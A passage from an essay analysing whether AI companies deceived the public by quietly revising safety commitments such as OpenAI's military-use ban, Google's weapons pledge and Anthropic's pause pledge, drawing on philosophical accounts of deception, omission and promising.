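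Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They acknowledge that a company might tighten its internal practice while simplifying its public text, and that some revisions may correct badly designed rules. But they object that outsiders can't tell which has happened unless the company publishes a changelog and its reasons.

Stelling and colleagues cite Anthropic's version 3.0 as a better example because the company published extensive reasoning for dropping its unilateral pause. Yet Zhu finds a strict rate of 67% for that revision, slightly worse than the average. The findings are compatible because Stelling and colleagues judged the company's reasons, while Zhu judged its list of changes.

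The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is harsher. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence on nine companies and graded each in six areas. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. The panel called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Anthropic still received the highest grade for its framework, a B−.

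These grades are the opinions of experts who weighed the evidence as they saw fit, and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The institute is also an advocate. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. When the index came out, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios. Anyone can still check the finding about pause pledges against the frameworks.

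The three pieces of research are not fully independent. Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, a nonprofit whose indicators and evidence the institute used to prepare material on safety frameworks for its reviewers. Zhu took some of the examples that guided the coding from the Stelling study. Their agreement that commitments have weakened is therefore weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

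The index also doesn't measure whether companies announced the changes. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a short summary from a Boston public radio station, introduced the index's findings by saying that leading companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. "Quietly" is wrong for several of the changes, since OpenAI, Meta and, in 2026, Anthropic disclosed their best-known concessions themselves. The word is much more accurate for Anthropic's 2024 revision and for Google DeepMind's decision to let competitors' risks inform its own deployments.

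## When does silence about a change amount to deception?

Zhu calls a change "silent" whenever the company's account leaves it out. Calling the silence deceptive also implies that somebody held a false belief and, on most definitions, that somebody else wanted them to hold it. The number of changes a company leaves out of its changelog therefore doesn't show whether it deceived anyone, or how many people it deceived.

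Silence about a change is seldom a lie. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Mahon reports that the most widely accepted definition of a lie requires a statement that the speaker disbelieves and wants someone else to believe. A person who says nothing makes no statement, so a "lie of omission" is not a lie on this definition. Silence can be a lie, however, when it has an agreed meaning. In a 1987 California case, a prospective juror, Eric Meza, stayed silent and did not raise his hand in response to questions. The law treated this as answering "no", which made him guilty of perjury. Fallis, in *Lying and omissions*, also accepts that silence can be a lie when it counts as communication. Leaving a change out of a changelog might therefore be a lie if the company had promised to list every change. Without such a promise, critics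 would have to accuse the company of deception rather than lying.

### Causing a false belief and allowing one

The traditional definition of deceiving is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false. An attempt that fools nobody is therefore not deception. In "The Intent to Deceive" (1977), Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argued for a much wider definition that also covers merely letting a false belief form or continue, as well as cases in which the victim ends up without a true belief but not with a false one.

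Take a shop that sells soap under a sign reading "No animal testing". One spring the owner starts to stock a cheaper brand that does test on animals, and takes down the sign. A regular customer doesn't notice. With the shop as the example, Chisholm and Feehan's categories look like this:

| Effect on a customer's beliefs | The owner causes it | The owner allows it |
|---|---|---|
| She gains a false belief | Puts up the sign while already stocking the cheaper brand | Hears another customer tell her, wrongly, that no brand here tests on animals, and says nothing |
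| She keeps a false belief | Shows her an old leaflet when she begins to wonder | Takes down the sign and leaves her to assume that the rule still holds |
| She loses a true belief | Muddles her until she no longer knows which brand tests | Lets her forget which brand tests |
| She continues to lack a true belief | Hides the supplier's letter about testing | Never raises the subject with a customer who has no opinion on it |

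A quiet revision allows people who believed the old text to keep a false belief, such as that Google's weapons pledge still holds. Someone who first read Google's principles in 2026 and never heard of the pledge only lacks a true belief, and many philosophers would not call that deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry illustrates the difference by comparing not knowing the capital of Estonia with thinking that it is Riga. Mahon, in *Secrets vs. Lies*, notes that Augustine and Aquinas did not count hiding the truth as deception.

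Many of the silent changes in Zhu's study probably deceived nobody for this reason. Few people had any belief about how OpenAI would treat a compressed copy of one of its models, so an unannounced footnote on the subject could hardly have left many people with a false belief. The silent revision rate therefore doesn't measure how often people were deceived.

Deception by omission means causing or sustaining a false belief by failing to say something. Chisholm and Feehan would apply the term even when nobody intended the result. That is far too broad, because it would make a deceiver of a passer-by who fails to notice a tourist misreading a map. In *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, Carson defines deception roughly as intentionally causing false beliefs, and distinguishes it from misleading and from withholding information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common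 usage in which people can mislead by accident or on purpose but can deceive only on purpose.

Philosophers also disagree about when silence is deceptive. Lycan, in *The morality of deception*, accepts that silence can sometimes deceive, but sees a "large and principled break" between misleading someone and merely not revealing what one knows. Jennifer Lackey, who works on lying by individuals and groups, gives more weight to concealment. According to Krstic (2021), in *Lying, Tell-Tale Signs, and Intending to Deceive*, she holds that a liar need only intend to be deceptive, which may involve concealing information. Concealing information takes more effort than withholding it. Larkfield, the imaginary company that deleted its ban on screening rental applicants, withheld information by not announcing the deletion. It would have concealed information if it had also persuaded an archive to delete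 the old page.

### An argument that quiet revisions deceive

Suppose a friend tells you that she will be in Lisbon in the first week of June, and you book a flight to join her. In April she decides to go to Oslo instead. She knows about your flight and doesn't tell you. She has treated you badly, but whether she has deceived you depends on why she kept quiet. She may have forgotten to tell you, or she may want you out of town that week.

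The case against a company that quietly revises a commitment has the same structure:

1. The company's earlier statement led people to believe that a rule or promise was in force.
2. The revision made that belief false.
3. Some of those people still hold it.
4. The company could foresee this and could correct the belief cheaply.
5. Having caused the belief, the company had a duty to correct it.
6. The company stayed silent so that the belief would last.

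If all six are true, the company deceived those people by omission, even on a definition that requires intention. Each of them can fail.

Silence about a change is deceptive only if the company's own words led people to believe something that the change made false. People often remember a commitment as broader than it was. If a customer took "No animal testing" to mean that the soap contained no animal fat, the mistake would be her own, and the owner would not deceive her by starting to sell soap made with tallow. Similarly, OpenAI's military ban prohibited certain uses by customers but did not guarantee that OpenAI would catch every soldier who used ChatGPT. A company is responsible for what a reasonable reader would take from its text, even if its admirers read much more into it.

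It also matters which belief the revision made false. A company that deletes its pledge not to build weapons may still make none that day, but anyone who believes the pledge is in force is now mistaken. That mistake is important because people rely on a promise for information about the future. The tenants' association that trusted Larkfield's housing ban wanted to know what letting agents would be unable to do next year, and it would have been wrong about that even if no agent had yet tried to do it.

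Evidence that people still hold the old belief is usually indirect, since nobody appears to have surveyed readers before and after a revision. But journalists were still quoting Anthropic's original promise to pause long after the company had replaced it, so people can keep believing an old version for a long time. News coverage will correct some readers within days, though the company can't take credit for a correction that somebody else made.

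For a major change, the easiest part of the argument to accept is that a correction would take little effort. Your friend could send a text message, the shopkeeper could put a card in the window, and a company could add a sentence to its blog post. A framework revision with 86 material changes is harder to summarise, but a redline would still show them all. Editors vary more in whether they can foresee that people will be misled. Anyone deleting a famous pledge can predict that people will go on believing it holds, but an editor who removes two words from a statement of scope may not realise that anybody relied on them.

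### Did the company have a duty to speak?

People leave most false beliefs uncorrected and do nothing wrong. An example from Mahon helps to show when silence becomes objectionable. You and a friend are at a conference in New York, discussing how to spend a free afternoon, and you don't mention a new gallery that you know she would like. Mahon thinks this is arguably wrong. If you had overheard a stranger having the same conversation, it would be much less clear that you had to interrupt, although the stranger would miss the gallery too.

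A company that publishes a pledge to win public trust is addressing the public, so it cannot reasonably treat readers as eavesdroppers when it withdraws the pledge. The company may object that it isn't in conversation with most of its readers, such as a tenants' association, and may not know they exist. But a shopkeeper could say the same about passers-by, even though she put up her sign for them to read.

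A better defence is that everyone knows policies change. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, whom Mahon discusses, argues that ordinary reticence is not dishonest, because people generally know the conventions for what others will leave unsaid. You don't deceive the passenger next to you on a plane by not mentioning your salary. Likewise, if readers knew that companies delete promises without mentioning it, they would stop treating old promises as current, and silence would mislead far fewer of them. But a warning that a policy "may change" isn't a warning that the company will keep quiet about an important change, especially when the company also publishes a changelog.

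Thomas Carson argues in his 2010 book that withholding information can be deception when there is "a clear expectation, promise, and/or professional obligation" to provide it. His example is a tax adviser who knows of an exemption that would save her client a lot of money but doesn't mention it. The client reasonably infers that there was no exemption to claim. A company that publishes a changelog gives its readers a similar reason to infer that an unmentioned rule has not changed. Their expectation is weaker than a paying client's, and it depends on how complete the company's earlier entries were.

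In his review of Carson's book, *Lying and Deception* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), Mahon accepts that the adviser deceives her client if she intends him to believe something false. But he doubts that a clear expectation of disclosure proves she has this intention. She might have forgotten the exemption or been too lazy to explain it. Either way she would have failed in her duty, but she would have deceived her client only if she wanted him to stay mistaken. Similarly, even strong evidence that a company should have announced a change does not show why it didn't.

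### Wanting the belief to last

A company may know that people will go on believing the old text still applies, yet stay silent for an unrelated reason, such as keeping the changelog short. Under the stricter definition, its silence is deceptive only if it wanted that belief to last, either as an end in itself or as a means to something else.

Another of Carson's examples, which the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece describes, shows how to tell the difference. A witness to a murder testifies that he did not see the defendant do it, because he fears the defendant will kill him otherwise. He needs to give the testimony, but he doesn't need anyone to believe it. Any false belief in the jury is a side effect. (Carson still counts the testimony as a lie, since he thinks lying does not require an intention to deceive.)

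One can therefore ask whether the company's silence would have achieved its purpose even if every reader had found out about the change anyway. If the company only wanted a short changelog, it would still have got one, so the readers' false belief was a side effect, even if the company foresaw it. But a company that stays silent to avoid bad headlines or a staff petition needs people not to know about the change. It is relying on their mistake, even if it feels no ill will towards them and thinks of the decision as ordinary public relations. I would not, however, infer that motive from the silence alone.

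 A company that wanted only brevity would have published the same changelog.

The motive for silence can also change over time. Your friend may honestly forget your flight in April. But if you tell her in May how much you are looking forward to Lisbon and she still says nothing, forgetfulness no longer explains her silence. Similarly, once a reporter or customer has pointed out that people still believe the old version, a company can hardly still call the omission an oversight if it leaves its notice unchanged.

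If a company only foresaw that readers would be misled, or was careless about it, Chisholm and Feehan would still call the result deception, and Carson would not. The disagreement is partly verbal, because readers are equally wrong in either case and may make the same bad decision. Carson says that deception generally harms people because they can't pursue their aims effectively on the basis of false beliefs, which is also true of false beliefs nobody intended. Intention matters more for blame. A careless company should fix its procedures and apologise, while a company that intended to mislead people has given them a reason to distrust its other statements.

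### Can a company intend to deceive?

It is hard to deny that companies can deceive, even though they don't have minds in the way a person does. An article on the Oxford University Press blog points out that groups lie fairly often, and gives a lightly fictionalised example in which the tobacco company Philip Morris knows of the evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint* (Hormio, 2022) quotes Lackey's definition, on which a group lies when it states something it believes to be false and intends to be deceptive in stating it.

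The difficulty is deciding whose thoughts count. On Hormio's account, a group believes something when a significant proportion of its "operative members" believe it in their roles and the matter falls within the group's concerns. Operative members are those with the authority to decide the question at hand. A school's teachers, for example, are operative members for lessons but not for meal planning. If intentions work similarly, the thoughts that count in a quiet revision are those of the people who had authority over the policy and its announcement.

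Larkfield's deletion could have happened in three ways. In the first, the head of policy tells the changelog's writer not to mention that the housing ban was deleted, because tenants' groups would complain. Larkfield then intends to deceive, even if most of its staff know nothing about it. In the second, the writer is summarising forty edits and misses the deletion. A junior lawyer notices the omission and is pleased, but has no say over the changelog, so the company does not intend to deceive. In the third, the writer doesn't know about the deletion, and the head of policy approves the draft because it doesn't mention the ban. Larkfield then deceives people through an employee who has done nothing dishonest.

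Hormio points out that a spokesperson may sincerely believe a statement that amounts to a lie by the group. So a company may have lied even if the person who wrote its notice was sincere. It also does not help a critic to show that someone at the company knew about the change, since that person may have had no part in the notice.

Hormio also proposes two conditions for an honest group statement. The statement should not conflict with what the group knows, or with the beliefs of the relevant people in it, unless the group gives a coherent rationale, and the group must have formed its position in good faith. Hormio intended these conditions for statements, not silences, but the demand for a rationale is also useful for judging unannounced changes. A company that explains why it changed its position gives outsiders something to check. If its explanation leaves out the change that most needs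 explaining, they have reason to ask whether the company reached its stated position in good faith, though a failure to explain does not prove that it lied.

### "The new text was public and true"

A company accused of deceiving people by silence will probably reply that its current policy was entirely accurate and was on its website for anyone to read.

The accuracy of the new text is a weak defence, because deception doesn't require a false statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend John asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend, Valentino, that week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call her reply a palter, a truthful statement used to mislead.

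A more serious point is that the text was public. Nobody hid anything, and some readers had good reason to look. A defence contractor building a product on OpenAI's models should read the current usage policy before relying on it, but it is less reasonable to expect this of a member of the public who remembers a pledge from the news. The friend who changed her plans might say that her new itinerary was in a shared calendar. That would be a fair answer if you had agreed to check the calendar, but it would sound like an excuse if she had told you about Lisbon over dinner.

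Publishing information can also fail to inform people if nothing draws attention to the part that matters. Mahon argues that people can be open with information in order to deceive, by not highlighting which parts are important. He mentions Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A reporter who questioned its accounts in 2000 worked from documents that Enron had prepared and distributed. If a company deletes a rule from its policy, the revised page no longer contains any text about that rule to highlight.

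Still, publicity is evidence about motive. A company that wanted readers to keep an old belief would be unwise to leave the previous version online with a link to it. Krstic argues that Pinocchio, whose nose grows when he lies, is not being deceptive if he means his statement and his nose together to reveal the whole truth. A policy page with a prominent link to its predecessor is a little like that, since the two pages together reveal what the new one leaves out. But everybody can see Pinocchio's nose, while readers learn what was removed only if they compare the two pages.

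### When a vague notice becomes a half-truth

So far we have considered a company that says nothing relevant. But OpenAI and Google both published notices, and a notice can mislead by what it implies. That is a separate argument for deception, and it doesn't depend on a duty to correct old beliefs.

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in a conversation normally follow certain maxims, and that listeners rely on this to work out what a speaker means. One maxim is "Make your contribution as informative as is required", given the purpose of the exchange. If you ask a colleague how the interviews went and she answers that two candidates were punctual, you will infer that she has nothing better to report, because you assume she would have mentioned anything more important.

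A reader can reason in the same way about a changelog entry that reports only "clearer" rules:

1. The purpose of a changelog is to tell readers about the changes that matter.
2. The company is presumably giving as much information as that purpose requires.
3. The removal of a whole ban would matter more than better wording.
4. If the company had removed a ban, it would therefore have mentioned it.
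5. So it probably removed nothing important.

The company never stated the conclusion, and it could have kept readers from drawing it by writing, without contradicting itself, "Our rules are now clearer, and we have removed the ban on military use." The original notice is therefore not a lie on the traditional definition. Some philosophers, however, count a deliberately false implication as a lie. Lycan distinguishes the two but finds no good argument that lying is morally worse, other things being equal, than deceiving by implication.

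Whether leaving a change out of a changelog misleads readers depends on what they expect the changelog to cover. If a company's entries have always been vague, readers have less reason to think that a new one covers everything important. A bare "Updated 10 January" implies almost nothing, because nobody could mistake it for a full description. An itemised list, such as OpenAI's twelve numbered changes of 2025, gives readers much more reason to think it is complete. A detailed but incomplete changelog can therefore mislead a trusting reader more than a date would.

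The word "clearer" implies that the substance of the rules is unchanged, because clarifying a rule normally means stating the same rule more plainly. If a man cuts his nephew out of his will and tells him he has "clarified" it, the nephew can object to the word "clarified" as well as to the omission. "We've updated our rules" would not have given readers the same assurance.

In Chisholm and Feehan's terms, a misleading notice can cause someone to keep a false belief, whereas silence would only allow it. They count this as deception by commission if the person would have given up the belief without the deceiver's act. This applies to a reader who was about to check the policy but decided not to after reading a notice describing the edit as a clarification. Mahon has proposed a stricter definition, which requires a deceiver to produce evidence for the false belief. This case meets that definition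 too, because a notice counts as evidence, though silence by itself may not.

The argument from half-truth covers fewer people, however, because most members of the public never read a changelog and so can't have been misled by one. The argument also doesn't settle whether the writer meant to mislead anyone, since the writer may have thought that "clearer" was a fair summary. Recklessness might be enough on one of Carson's definitions, which requires only that the deceiver not believe what he wants the other person to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Michael, who convinces Gertrude that a bridge is safe when he has no idea whether it is. A company does the same if it wants readers to think nothing important has changed but hasn't checked.

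### The verdict on OpenAI and Google

Both companies meet most of the conditions for deception by silence:

| Condition | OpenAI, January 2024 | Google, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Its words produced the belief | Yes, if the belief was that its rules barred military customers | Yes; the chief executive announced the pledge |
| The revision made the belief false | Yes | Yes, if the belief was that Google had a standing pledge |
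| Some people still held it | Very likely, although The Intercept reported the change within two days | Very likely, although reporters noticed the same day |
| It could foresee this and correct it cheaply | Yes; a reporter had asked about the ban eight months earlier | Yes; the pledge followed a revolt by its own staff |
| It had a duty to correct the belief | Fairly strong, because it kept a changelog | Strong, because it had made the pledge to the public |
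| It wanted the belief to last | Unproven | Unproven |

The fairer charge against OpenAI is that it told a half-truth, because its changelog entry was true but implied that the rules were much the same. An OpenAI executive soon described the old rule as a blanket prohibition, so the company evidently understood that it had done more than reword the rule.

It is less certain that OpenAI intended to give that impression. According to its spokesperson, the company lifted the ban on purpose, but it could still have described the rewrite carelessly. The spokesperson's quick admission also makes a determined attempt to hide the change less likely. On the available evidence, OpenAI misled readers of its changelog, but nobody has shown that it deceived them in the stricter sense.

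The argument from silence is stronger against Google than against OpenAI, and the argument from half-truth is weaker. Google itself had made a public promise, and the people who believed it included employees who had helped bring it about. Google therefore had more reason to tell them about the change than OpenAI had to tell people who had only read its rules for customers. But Google announced a new focus rather than calling the revision a clarification. A new focus suggests that something else may have been dropped, and the passage on national security was a further hint. The most misleading part of Google's post was the reassurance about prohibitions in its product policies.

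The evidence about Google's motive is mixed. Google announced the revision on its main blog and left the 2018 pledge online with a link to the new page, which a company trying to preserve the old belief probably would not have done. It sent the same post to reporters who asked about the deletion. This could not deceive the reporters, who already knew, but it did not help readers who would depend on Google's answer. Hassabis later said that nothing about the principles had changed, which fits poorly with Hormio's demand for coherence. He may have meant the values behind the list, in which case the remark was sincere but still likely to mislead.

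Google's silence became harder to excuse after the three senators' letter, because the company then knew that its notice had not mentioned the pledge's removal. It left the removal out again in its annual report a year later. By then most people with a close interest in the pledge had probably learned that it was gone, so the second omission may have left few of them mistaken, but it is much less likely than the first to have been an oversight.

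## Are people who relied on the earlier version owed notice?

A company can owe people notice even if it never meant to deceive them. Suppose an editor at Larkfield accidentally left the deletion of the housing ban out of the announcement. The tenants' association still kept telling its members that letting agents couldn't use the model, and a one-sentence notice from Larkfield would have stopped this. Whether Larkfield owed the association that notice depends partly on what kind of statement the ban was.

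### Promise, policy or prediction?

In *A simple theory of promising*, Owens (2006) gives the example of a friend who is hiring a coach to take people to a demonstration. You can predict that you will be there, tell her that you have decided to go, or promise to go. In each case, you mustn't mislead her, and you must warn her if you are no longer coming so that she can give your seat to someone else. Only a promise also obliges you to go. You can avoid that obligation by adding "but I'm not promising", but you must still warn her if your plans change. To escape the duty to warn, you would have to take back the information itself, for instance by telling her not to save you a seat.

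AI companies have published statements of all these kinds:

| Text | Wording | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policy | "you cannot use our services for"; "We update as we learn" | A rule in force now |
| Google's AI principles, 2018 | "AI applications we will not pursue" | A firm intention, close to a promise |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Companies "intend" to follow them until regulation takes over | An intention with a stated end |
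| Anthropic's framework, 2023 | "we commit to pause" | A promise |
| Anthropic's safety roadmap, 2026 | Public goals "rather than being hard commitments" | A target |

OpenAI hasn't promised to keep its policy the same forever, but people who make plans based on it are entitled to public notice when it changes.

Google's wording is harder to classify. Owens discusses a similar case from the lawyer Charles Fried. A man sells you a house, keeps the empty lot next door and tells you he intends to build a home for himself there. Several years later he sells the lot to someone who builds a petrol station. Owens thinks the man need not have wronged you if he was sincere and promised nothing, though you might insist that in the circumstances he was committing himself. Google's circumstances suggest a commitment, because its staff had just revolted over a military contract and the company was trying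 to reassure them.

The White House commitments are unusual in having a stated duration. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) reports that the companies said they intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. So neither the end of the Biden administration nor the rescission of Biden's executive order on AI ended the commitments. A stated end also tells people how long they can rely on a commitment, so a company that drops it early has more to explain than one that never said how long its commitment would last. However, the end is vague when laws cover only some of the same issues. California and New York now require developers to publish safety frameworks, but those laws don't cover the companies' commitment to support research on problems such as climate change.

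### Scanlon's two duties

In "Promises and Practices" (1990) and later in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that breaking a promise is wrong for much the same reason as misleading people about what you are going to do. Pomona College's course notes *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) list four principles in his theory, which Scanlon labels M, D, L and F. M forbids manipulating people by giving them false expectations about what you will do, and D requires care not to create such expectations when people could lose by relying on them.

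L and F matter most for revisions. Under L, the duty to prevent loss, if you have led someone to expect something and they stand to lose significantly by it, you must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. You can do what they expect, warn them in time, or compensate them. F, the duty of fidelity, is stricter. Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, gives its conditions in full. Put in terms of a promise to a friend, they are:

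1. You freely and deliberately lead her to expect that you will do something unless she agrees to let you off.
2. You know that she wants to be sure of it.
3. You are trying to make her sure, and have good reason to think you have succeeded.
4. She knows that you have these beliefs and intentions.
5. You want her to know this, and you know that she does.
6. She is aware of that too.

If all six conditions hold, you must do what you said you would unless she releases you or you have a special justification. A warning is not enough, even if she hasn't changed her plans because of what you said. Thomsen explains why with the example of a mother who asks her son to promise that he will look after his younger brother on a trip abroad. She wants peace of mind, but above all she wants the boy to be safe. If the elder son rang from the airport to say he had changed his mind, his warning would not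 give her what she had asked for.

If Google had emailed all its staff a month before deleting its weapons pledge, that might have satisfied the duty to prevent loss, since employees could have objected or looked for other work. It would not have satisfied the duty of fidelity, because they wanted Google to stay out of weapons, not just advance warning that it might build them. For that, Google would have needed their consent or a special justification. It would still have owed them the email, since people can't release a company from a promise, or judge its reasons for breaking one, unless they know it wants to break it.

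Fidelity is harder to apply to the general public. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), most theories require the recipient of a promise to respond in some way, such as by accepting it or coming to expect that the promisor will keep it. Most people who heard about Google's pledge had no dealings with the company. Nobody could consent on behalf of them all, so if Google had needed everyone's consent to drop the pledge, only a special justification would have freed it. It seems more plausible that Google owed fidelity at most to the employees it was trying to reassure, and owed a warning to everyone else who could foreseeably lose by relying on the pledge.

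### Two rival accounts

Owens rejects the view that promises bind because people need reliable information. Suppose you will enjoy a party only if one guest stays away. He assures you that he will be ill in bed, because his doctor has told him to expect side effects from a vaccine. If the doctor is wrong, the guest may come, though he should perhaps warn you. If he had promised to stay away, he would have to do so, even though the medical forecast may have been a more reliable guide to his behavior. Owens concludes that a promise gives you both information and the authority to decide whether the guest has to stay away.

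On Owens's account, a company makes a promise only if it intends to give someone else authority over what it does. Google and Anthropic both kept the power to amend their own texts, so Owens's theory leaves them freer to change their minds than Scanlon's duty of fidelity would. It leaves them no freer to do so without notice, because the duty to warn comes from having given people information they may act on.

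Shiffrin (2007), in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, is stricter. On Scanlon's view, a promise binds you only if the other person comes to expect that you will keep it. Critics call this circular. Suppose you promise to mow a neighbour's lawn. You are obliged to mow it only if she expects you to, but she expects you to because you are obliged. Scanlon replies that she has another reason to expect it, since she knows you think it wrong to mislead her about your intentions and can infer that you intend to mow the lawn.

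Shiffrin would drop the requirement of belief. In an example she adapts from Scanlon, a man lends money to a friend who sincerely promises to repay it. The lender has seen the friend break such promises before and doesn't expect to get his money back. Shiffrin argues that the friend still owes him the money, simply because he promised.

Scanlon's and Shiffrin's theories differ on what Anthropic owed people like Eliezer Yudkowsky, who by his own account never believed in its policy. Under Scanlon's duty of fidelity, Anthropic owed them nothing. Under Shiffrin's theory, their distrust doesn't cancel the company's obligation, so a company can't free itself by becoming known for breaking its word. Her theory fits corporations awkwardly, though, because she bases the power to promise on what people need for close and respectful relationships.

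### Who relied on the old text?

Employees probably had the most to lose. Someone who joins a company because of its safety policy may turn down other jobs and can't easily reverse the decision. With notice, they could object before the change or start looking elsewhere. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that many people had relied on Anthropic's promise to pause, including when choosing a career. Holden Karnofsky replied that this was probably true to some extent, but he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what and who had made important plans because of it.

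In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic employee Drake Thomas acknowledged that the policy had "definitely played some role" in recruiting people concerned about safety, though he thought talk of Anthropic not pushing the frontier of AI had mattered more. He also said that he and other employees had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were. His account is better evidence than the commenter's because he was admitting something unfavorable to his own side, but he didn't say how many recruits were affected.

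The timing could also have disadvantaged recruits. Thomas recalled that Anthropic's staff had wide access to early discussion of something like version 3.0 by January 2025, thirteen months before the company published it. In the meantime, Anthropic issued version 2.2, which still described the framework as a public commitment. A recruit who accepted a job that summer because of this description might have learned in the first week that colleagues were already discussing its replacement.

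Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance at Cambridge, asked when Anthropic had decided that its commitments depended on a favourable environment. Thomas replied that there had been no such moment, only drafts and a gradual change in thinking. Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the changes only shortly before publication. That is a fair reason not to announce a decision in early 2025. But on Owens's account, you should warn people once their expectation is likely to prove false, even if you have not made a final decision. Anthropic could hardly have published every draft, but it could have told candidates once it expected to drop the commitment to pause.

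Customers are easier to notify, since a company usually has their contact details. They seldom lose anything when the company deletes a ban, though a charity that chose a supplier for refusing military work might want to switch. There is little public evidence of such customers. Customers have more to lose from a new ban, which withdraws a permission, and Shiffrin argues that someone who withdraws a permission has a duty to tell the person who had it. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it plausible that safety-conscious investors had relied on Anthropic's commitments too, but he couldn't confirm it. Thomas declined to discuss fundraising, except to point out that the company's first major round came well before the policy.

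Governments could have done the most with notice, because they can replace a voluntary commitment with a law. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reports that President Biden called the 2023 commitments "real" and "concrete". A year later, AI safety measures still depended mainly on voluntary commitments, and the United States had no binding rules to make companies follow through. Ó hÉigeartaigh suspects that companies used if-then commitments to argue against stricter regulation when governments were more open to it. Thomas says the purpose was instead to show that such commitments worked, so that governments could write them into law. Anthropic cites laws in California, New York and the European Union as partial successes of this kind. Neither side can show what lawmakers would have done without the commitments.

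A government that assumed companies were keeping their White House commitments also relied heavily on trust. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on thirty indicators, based on their disclosures by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, and eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights. A low score doesn't prove a breach, since a company may do things it doesn't disclose, but the White House had set up no way to monitor compliance. Officials could not have learned from notice of a revision whether companies had followed the old version. Thirty days' notice would also do little to help a legislature, which may need a year or more to pass a law.

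Members of the public mostly rely on a commitment by holding back from something, such as campaigning for regulation. This is hard to document, though there is some evidence about Anthropic's critics. One complained that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, says such replies were routine. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the text was clear, not that Anthropic would never change it, and Thomas thought people had taken the remark out of context. But anyone who dropped a criticism after such a reply had relied on the commitment, and could have resumed the criticism after learning of the change.

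### "Nobody reads these pages"

A company might object that hardly anyone reads its policies, so hardly anyone can have relied on them. This is often true of obscure clauses. If nobody stood to lose anything when OpenAI added its footnote on compressed models, Scanlon's duty to prevent loss didn't require a warning, though OpenAI might have had other reasons to list the change.

The objection is much weaker for well-known commitments, because people can rely on them without reading the text. Larkfield's tenants trusted their association, which had read the policy for them. Many of Google's employees probably learned of its weapons pledge from colleagues or the news. Companies encourage such reliance when they publicise their commitments, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

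How much the objection matters also depends on one's theory of promising. Judith Jarvis Thomson, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats a promise as an invitation to rely on the promisor. On her view, breaking it wrongs someone only if they suffer a loss, so a lack of readers would be a good defence. Scanlon's duty of fidelity requires only that someone came to believe the promise, and Shiffrin doesn't require even that.

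The objection also conflicts with another common defence, that the new text was on the website for anyone to see. If hardly anyone reads the page, hardly anyone will learn of the change from it. The company can't blame readers for a lack of diligence either, because Zhu found that even someone who studied companies' own accounts of their revisions would miss about two-thirds of the material changes to their safety frameworks.

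### Does a right to revise cancel reliance?

Scanlon would let a company avoid the duty of fidelity just by saying something like "This is what I intend to do, but I may change my mind." He thinks it fair to ask this of people who don't want to commit themselves, because it is so easy to say. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all warned that their texts might change, which helps them answer the complaint that they had no right to change them.

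Warning readers that a policy may change does much less to excuse a company for not announcing a change than for making one. Suppose a friend is saving you a seat on a coach on Saturday. If you tell her you may change your mind, she knows your plans are uncertain, but she still doesn't know on Saturday morning whether your seat is free. A right to revise could mean "We will do this until we decide otherwise" or "We will do this until we tell you otherwise." The first gives readers almost nothing to rely on, since the company may already have decided otherwise. A company that publishes numbered versions and a changelog encourages the second reading, so people expect notice.

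The people who designed safety frameworks had something like the second reading in mind. Karnofsky quotes the 2023 post in which METR introduced the idea. METR suggested that companies could allow themselves to go ahead if less careful rivals were rushing forward, but that they should be explicit about this with their employees, their boards and the authorities. Karnofsky also says that the commitments were never meant to be ironclad. He expected them to work because falling short of a published standard would embarrass a company. If so, a company that quietly lowers the standard avoids that embarrassment.

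Habryka thinks a company that can freely revise its policy has not committed itself at all. By his reasoning, Anthropic should have called its policy an internal document, published for transparency, that promised nothing about the future. Karnofsky had already answered a similar objection when he wrote in his post that "we can revise anytime" was a poor description of a process that had taken him about a year. He wanted some friction in revising the policy, though less than he had faced. A reader who knew about this friction could reasonably have relied on Anthropic to avoid changing the policy on a whim, but not to keep it forever.

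Karnofsky and his critics also disagree about how large a change readers should have expected. Another commenter argued that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the commitments to pause. Karnofsky said he had always expected something more drastic, because other large projects he had worked on had ended up almost unrecognisable. His expectation seems sincere, but Anthropic's readers didn't share his experience, and the company had called the policy "a living document" without saying that it might drop the central promise. The further a revision departs from what readers expect, the more they need a specific warning rather than a general one.

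### Abandoning a commitment and not saying so

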